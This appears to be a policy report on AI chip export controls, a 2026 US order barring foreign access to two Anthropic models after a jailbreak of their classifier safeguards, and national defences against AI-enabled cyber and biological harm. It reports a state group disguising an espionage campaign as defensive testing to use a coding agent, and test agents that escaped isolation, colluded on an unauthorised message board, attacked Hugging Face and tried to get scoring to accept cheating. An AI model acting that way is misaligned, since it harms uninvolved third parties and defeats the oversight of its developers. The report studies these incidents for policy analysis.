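The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share work over a network as a single system. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule will interfere with training more than with everyday use, because the chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly, which makes the work hard to divide among unconnected sites. Running a finished model is easy to divide, since each user's request can go to any site. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Chinese laboratories may respond by training in China and running their models abroad.

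Two other gaps look harder to police. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or a social media user sees next. ByteDance, which built TikTok, and the retailer Alibaba have an enormous legitimate need for such systems, but they also develop frontier models and could use the same chips for those. The rule covers exports and overseas transfers, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks this probably happens already, but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can more easily gather intelligence on computers on its own soil.

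The second main part of the rule deals with physical smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that they will be sent on elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a design from a suspect country is harmless, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

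The bureau is relying on other governments and says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on those that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade ministry has said it will not let the country be used to get around export controls. But Malaysian law permits some re-exports, and the country has invested heavily in becoming a centre for this business.

The rule may also face a legal challenge, since the bureau's authority has traditionally covered goods in transit. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give the bureau explicit power over remote access, according to the technology site Gear Live, but the Senate had not voted by the summer. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which also reports that Nvidia has told partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast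 Asian countries.

### How much got through?

SemiAnalysis has published the largest estimate of smuggling. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. The figure excludes chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the total is between 750,000 and a million chips. The estimate comes from a commercial model that tracks where chips go after production, and outsiders cannot easily check it. SemiAnalysis repeated the estimate in December in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which called the smuggling undeniable.

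Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Carnegie finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips accessed remotely in Southeast Asia. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in November described giant data centres in Malaysia as a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026) responds in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* that most of what the newspaper described was legal and that the US government had chosen to allow it. The 2009 opinion supports him on the law. Much of what people call the failure of the controls was therefore a decision not to apply them.

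The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, involves both routes. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was lawful. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The alleged diversion is unproven. There were no public charges or court filings as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed officials.

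The Commerce Department says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a less flattering account from *The New York Times*. Commerce replies that it followed proper procedure. Singapore has investigated whether somebody made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onwards, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia has since reinstated him (CBS News, *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*, 2026).

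Whatever the courts decide about Megaspeed, the affair has shown that enforcement competes with diplomacy. Tang reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Commerce Department, wrote the November rule.

### How short of chips is China?

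Chinese developers' own statements suggest that they are short of chips despite the many leaks in the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to having used less compute in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less.

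Developers' complaints about chips fit what Chinese companies do. These companies rent thousands of chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones, which they would hardly do if they could get something as good at home. Chips are also a good excuse for a disappointing model, but a company hurts itself by telling investors and customers that it is falling behind.

The figures for domestic production support the same conclusion, though they vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. If both Huawei's plan and the SemiAnalysis estimate are about right, the smuggled chips amount to more than a year of that production, even before allowing for the H200's greater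 speed than the 910C.

Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. This probably overstates the gap in computing power available to the two countries' companies, because Epoch AI counts a data centre in Johor as Malaysian even if ByteDance rents all of it, and owners of smuggled chips do not disclose them.

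China's response to the H200 is the best evidence for the opposite view. If Chinese companies were desperate for chips, they should have rushed to buy the H200 once Washington allowed it. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

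China could still be short of chips despite weak demand for the H200. The Chinese government has pressed its technology companies to buy domestic processors, so some companies may have wanted H200s but thought it unwise to order them. They could also rent newer Blackwell chips abroad, without the conditions attached to an H200 licence. If the November rule actually restricts renting, H200 orders should rise in 2027, unless Beijing is willing to let Chinese developers go short of chips.

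### How many months does a shortage cost?

Nobody can observe what China's models would be like without export controls, but the previous section's formula for the follower's delay, log R / log g, gives a rough idea of how much the controls could slow China. With g at 6.25, halving the follower's compute doubles R, which adds log 2 / log 6.25 years, or about four and a half months, to the delay. To add a year, the controls would have to cut the follower's compute to less than a sixth of what it would otherwise be.

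By the same formula, if smuggling raises China's chip supply by a quarter, it shortens the delay by about a month and a half. If rented and smuggled chips together make up half of what Chinese developers train on, cutting off all of them would add four and a half months to the delay. Export controls can therefore leak a good deal and still preserve most of the delay, but even controls with no leaks would not put China years behind.

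The effect on the release dates of Chinese models is probably smaller than these figures. The formula is based only on compute, and Chinese developers have reached given levels sooner than their compute alone would predict. The effect is also gradual, since chips already installed stay useful for several years. But a chip shortage also limits how many copies of its models a country can run, which the delay doesn't measure.

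### What is a lead worth?

Suppose a new model makes some kind of attack much easier, and defenders need D months with it to find and fix the weaknesses it exposes. If attackers get an equivalent model L months after defenders do, people are exposed for D − L months, or not at all if L is larger. For example, if the defence takes six months, a four-month lead leaves people exposed for two months, while an eight-month lead leaves no exposure.

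This is the best argument for controls that only delay. Four extra months is a small gain from a policy that has disrupted a global industry, but it can eliminate a dangerous period. The benefit is limited, though. In this example, the first two months eliminate that period and the other two are only a margin of safety. For a threat that takes two years to defend against, four extra months shorten the exposure from 20 months to 16, which helps but would not make anyone feel safe.

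UK AISI estimates the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models at four to seven months. If defenders need roughly six months, a small change in the gap matters a lot now, because it could decide whether they have enough time. The six-month figure is only an illustration, though, and a hospital with old equipment may need much longer than a browser company.

The calculation assumes that defenders use the time. If they wait three months before starting, perhaps because the developer is still deciding who may have the model, the result changes considerably:

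| Lead, in months | Exposure if a six-month defence starts at once | Exposure if it starts three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Starting repairs three months earlier does as much good as extending the lead by three months, and it requires no export controls. A government that gains a longer lead but leaves its own hospitals and power companies unrepaired wastes most of that lead.

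The right countries also need time to use the defensive model. A state that receives it five months after the Americans has only three months left of an eight-month lead. It would be exposed for three months even if it began work the day the model arrived. If attackers can then reach American companies through that state's networks, the United States is not fully protected either.

The calculation also assumes that the controls do not shorten the lead later by speeding up China's own chip industry. For example, they might raise the lead from four months to eight for three years, but then cause Chinese chips to arrive early and cut it to two months, when it would otherwise have stayed at four. For a defence that takes six months, the controls would eliminate the two months of exposure for the first three years, but double it to four months afterwards. Whether the controls are worthwhile overall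 depends on which period brings the more dangerous models, and on whether defenders use the first three years to learn to work faster.

It is hard to tell how far the controls have sped up the development of Chinese substitutes. China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2022, and its *Made in China 2025* plan dates from 2015. The controls gave private companies a reason to follow the plan, because Washington could cut off their suppliers at any moment. By 2026 the change seems to have gone too far for a few licences to reverse. The Institute for Security and Technology found that H200 sales did not appear to be altering China's push to replace American technology. Relaxing the controls now would therefore do little to slow Chinese substitutes, which weakens one of the main arguments for relaxing them. But the November rule could still speed up their development, because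 companies that had avoided Huawei's chips by renting Nvidia's in Malaysia may now have to buy from Huawei and help it to improve.

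## What happened when Washington barred foreigners from two AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. The US government had never before used export controls to block access to finished models, whereas chip controls only limit what a rival can build.

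### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that wanted to find and fix software flaws. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

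Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with senior officials on 11 June. Officials telephoned Anthropic the next day. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that the jailbreak was narrow. The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

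### A letter to one company

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence, with immediate effect. The bureau usually controls a product by publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. They had never used one against all foreigners.

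In a letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included "deemed exports".

Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to India. The reasoning is that the engineer could carry the knowledge home. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign, wherever they were born.

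Using a chatbot probably does not fit this definition. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable 5 user sees neither. The user gets an answer, while the weights and code stay on Anthropic's servers. The government could reply that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the essay points out that the deemed export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes an enormous number of exchanges, so it would be a better reason to limit heavy users than to bar a foreigner from asking one question.

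Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a more promising argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop hacking tools. This could cover a working exploit, but it would hardly cover help with a school essay. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

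Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to demand a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but knows of no precedent for using this power to justify a worldwide licence requirement. The order also conflicted with the bureau's published opinions that remote use of software is not an export.

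### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where a user is but not their nationality, so it can't distinguish a French student in Boston from an American one. Business accounts make checking harder because a single account may serve thousands of employees. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic could not realistically leave the models on.

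Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed available. According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) add in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, which strengthened the case for those countries to build their own AI.

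The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control might bar some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) claim in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban locks out most of the engineers at American laboratories, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. That is probably an exaggeration, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect.

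### What was the danger?

Officials gave several reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, but gave no evidence. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official complained to Fox Business of Anthropic's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*), but a source close to the company denied in the same article that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic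 said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. If the problem was the jailbreak, nationality hardly mattered, because an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. Repairing the classifier would protect everyone. A ban on foreigners makes more sense against foreign spies, if they cannot borrow an American's account. If the government mainly wanted time to protect its own networks, it was using denial as a means of shielding.

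Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said it had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic objected that recalling models over such findings would stop all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It was less dismissive on 30 June, when it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic also reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the ban did not stop foreign spies from getting this particular ability.

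Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong reason to want that result. Fox Business reported a much more serious problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. The outcome fits Anthropic's account better, because the government let Fable 5 return after a fix aimed at the one technique in Amazon's report. If officials had thought the model's full abilities were exposed, they would probably have asked for more.

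Some critics suspected that the order stemmed from a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a short list of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Anthropic, however, had received a letter threatening prosecution rather than a request.

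### Exceptions, then withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies, government agencies and other institutions. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

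Under this exception, access to Mythos 5 depended largely on a person's employer rather than their nationality. An Indian engineer at an approved company could now use the model, while in practice an American at an unapproved company could not. Foreign organisations still had to wait. Semafor reports that American officials had worried about one of Anthropic's earlier partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, because they thought it had close links to China.

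Four days later Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often.

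Anthropic had also promised, according to the German broadcaster DW, to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It offered officials earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters quote Lutnick reserving the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the classifier or the promises mattered more. Either way, the government had used a law about foreigners to gain influence over what an American company releases to anyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said that it undercut safety and governance worldwide.

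### Encryption

The US government had tried to keep software from foreigners before. In the early 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. American companies could sell browsers with 128-bit keys at home but generally had to limit foreign versions to 40 bits. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using spare computing time on ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key would have taken the same machines 2⁸⁸ times as long.

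Export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote a free program called PGP, which reached the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters later published the code of a newer version as a book, carried it to Europe and scanned it into a computer. American judges began to treat source code as constitutionally protected speech. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls and let companies export strong commercial encryption after a single technical review.

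The controls failed because the mathematics was public, the programs were small and ran on any computer, and foreign companies could write their own. But for much of the 1990s, most people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their browsers, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. The weak export-grade keys also outlasted the policy, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using them.

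An open-weight model is much like PGP, since nobody can recall the copies. Fable 5's users never had a copy, so it disappeared everywhere within hours, whereas officials in the 1990s could not have withdrawn PGP. Frontier models also take scarce chips and a lot of money to build, so far fewer foreign companies can produce a substitute than could replace PGP.

### COCOM

The other precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States and its West European allies set up in 1949. Japan joined soon afterwards. Its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced civilian technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. COCOM had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws. An exception for a major item needed every member's consent.

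COCOM probably worked better than the encryption controls. Many of the goods it controlled were machines that only a few countries could make, and most of those countries were members. Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones, though central planning was also to blame and nobody can say how much of the delay COCOM caused. Some companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied equipment that the Soviet navy could use to make quieter submarine propellers. The members dissolved COCOM in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

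The chip controls resemble COCOM because they depend on the few countries that make the equipment, but the June order does not resemble it much. Washington acted alone, with no agreed list, and its allies were among those who lost access. Foreigners who lost Fable 5 could also download Chinese open-weight models that were only months behind, while the Soviet Union had no such ready substitute for Western computers.

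### Sorting users by passport

The American government could cut off everyone's access to a hosted model in an evening, but it could not cut off only foreigners. With more notice, it might have managed the narrower ban. Companies that handle controlled designs already check their staff's citizenship, and an AI company could ask every user for identity papers, as banks do. This would drive away some customers, and a spy could still use a front company or a stolen account. The list of approved organisations is easier to run, because Anthropic can check an organisation once and hold it responsible for its staff. The list suits a restricted model such as Mythos 5 much better than a product for the general public.

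The shutdown also hurt defenders, because for two weeks Anthropic's partners could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws. Dawn reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The order could give defenders more time only for repairs that did not need the model.

The controls lasted eighteen days, which is too short a time to judge what a longer ban would do. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by several months, so no rival could have caught up before the controls ended. A year-long ban might have slowed distillation, but Anthropic might also have lost most of its foreign customers. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, which Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as the market's reply. However, Z.ai must have built the model well before 12 June, so the release was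 good marketing but isn't evidence of how many customers would have left. No one has publicly identified an attack that the order prevented, although a successful ban might leave no visible trace.

The legal question also stayed open. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence behind the order and whether open-weight models had the same abilities. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, which left no order for a judge to block.

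## Can a country protect itself from AI built or misused abroad?

A country can protect itself from most of the AI-assisted attacks that officials have described so far, but it needs help from foreigners to do so. Shielding doesn't require keeping a model away from attackers, as denial does. It only requires that the attackers fail, or that the damage is bearable when they succeed. How far one state can manage this alone depends on the type of harm:

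| Harm | How it crosses a border | What one state can do alone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Over the internet | Repair and watch its own networks | Strong, with many real attacks |
| Loss of control over AI agents | Over the internet, from a developer's computers | Secure its networks, but not inspect foreign laboratories | Real incidents, but no clear case across a border |
| Biological attack | With infected travellers | Detect outbreaks, stockpile medicines, close the border | Thin, mostly tests of what models know |
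| Financial contagion | Through banks, markets and shared suppliers | Make banks hold more capital and keep backups | Good for finance in general, thin for AI |

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-documented cross-border attack used an American model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) and disguised the attack as defensive testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. People stepped in only at a few decision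 points.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model exaggerated some findings and made others up, so the operators had to check them. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the labour the group saved, not of the extra damage it did. Nobody outside the group knows how many organisations it would have attacked without the model.

A country that had banned every Chinese model would have been no safer from this campaign, because the group used Anthropic's models. Anthropic did not offer them in China, but its restrictions failed to keep the group out. Anthropic could still notice the campaign and close the accounts, which no developer could have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

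### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers now use open models too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers take automated tools that security professionals built for authorised testing and run them with cheap open models or with closed models they access through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools against the European Commission in October.

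The clearest numbers come from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. AI is suspected of causing many, but not all, of these breaches. Reports are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier may lead many of its customers to file one.

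On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police. ("Super intelligence" here means AI; according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, an executive order directs the FBI to use the term instead.) Skinner adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend American civilian networks, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

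Together these reports are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks rose in several countries at about the same time, but weaker evidence of where the attackers were. The FBI named no culprits in its December warning, and a count of breaches can't show who was responsible. The attackers' location hardly matters to the people securing a network, since the same repairs keep out foreign and domestic attackers. It matters more to the police, who can arrest a hacker at home but may be unable to reach one abroad.

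### Is good security practice enough?

The NCSC's main message in November was that attackers were using no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The automated tools are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, at least until somebody builds stealthier ones. Woodward and Rogoyski say much the same about earlier AI-assisted campaigns, which relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

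Suppose attackers try a known flaw on 1,000 organisations, and 5 per cent have not installed the update that fixes it. The attackers get into 50. If AI lets them try 100,000 similar organisations, they get into 5,000. Organisations that have installed the update are still protected, however many attempts the attackers make. A government that cuts the share of organisations without the update from 5 per cent to 1 per cent prevents 4,000 of those break-ins, and it can do so without an agreement with a rival.

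The flaws found in PHP in October 2026 were a harder test because they were new. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to help find two critical flaws, which they reported, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The defenders did well, although they had the advantage of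 finding the flaws first.

Other software provides similar evidence. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Officials said on 3 November that they had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the "marked rise" in attacks that the NCSC announced three weeks later, because attackers who can still get in through old weaknesses have little need for new ones.

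Good security practice may not be enough to protect a network for much longer. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find, and it followed many recommended security practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

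OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC had reported as recently as March that no public model could carry out a realistic attack on a simulated company from start to finish.

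The testers had again switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, a model this capable will become available for anyone to download between roughly March and June 2027. The NCSC's remark about good practice applies to the attackers of autumn 2026, who mostly have weaker models. On the day of the Astra results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

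Defenders can use the same models to test their own networks, and at $168 a run this is far cheaper than hiring experts. Fixing the weaknesses the models find is harder. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI favours attackers for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (summarised in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital can't risk crashing its own.

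### When a developer loses control

An attack can also start without anyone intending it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators published separate findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

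METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept cheating.

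Woodward and Rogoyski object to the common claim that these agents had "gone rogue". They think the models did what people had told them to do, and they blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right about who was responsible. But OpenAI had not intended its agents to cooperate or to attack another company, so it is still reasonable to say it lost control of them.

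It is unclear whether the intrusion crossed a national border. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, although Hugging Face also has an office in Paris and users worldwide. The case is therefore weak evidence that runaway agents have already harmed foreigners, but much stronger evidence that they can harm people who have no say over the developer. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to test its models with reduced safeguards, and a foreign company would have had none either.

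This was not the only such incident. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so ordinary security would have stopped many of them.

A foreign government has few other options. It can set conditions for AI products sold in its market, but these might not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were part of an internal test. Investigating an incident afterwards is also difficult. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case, OpenAI let three investigators work at its offices for a total of six days and could redact their report. A foreign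 government could ask for the same access but would have trouble forcing OpenAI to grant it.

### Biological misuse

A contagious disease could do more damage abroad than any of the cyberattacks described so far, but the evidence that AI would help someone start an outbreak is limited, and comes mainly from tests of what models know and how much they help beginners. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities.

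Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the others with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. This result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much less so about those of December 2026, because they are far more capable.

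Acting alone, a country can only partly prevent AI misuse. For example, laboratories order custom-made DNA by post, often from another country, and many suppliers check the orders for dangerous sequences. A government can require suppliers on its territory to run these checks, but an attacker elsewhere can look for a careless supplier. The checks also need updating. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past the checking software. The team had already worked with suppliers on a fix, which reached several countries without a treaty.

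If prevention fails, border controls can still delay the harm. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and kept Covid-19 largely out until late 2021, by which time it had vaccinated most adults. Few countries could copy this, since New Zealand is a remote island state. The closure also separated families and devastated tourism, and its success depended on a vaccine that German and American companies developed during the delay.

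### Financial contagion

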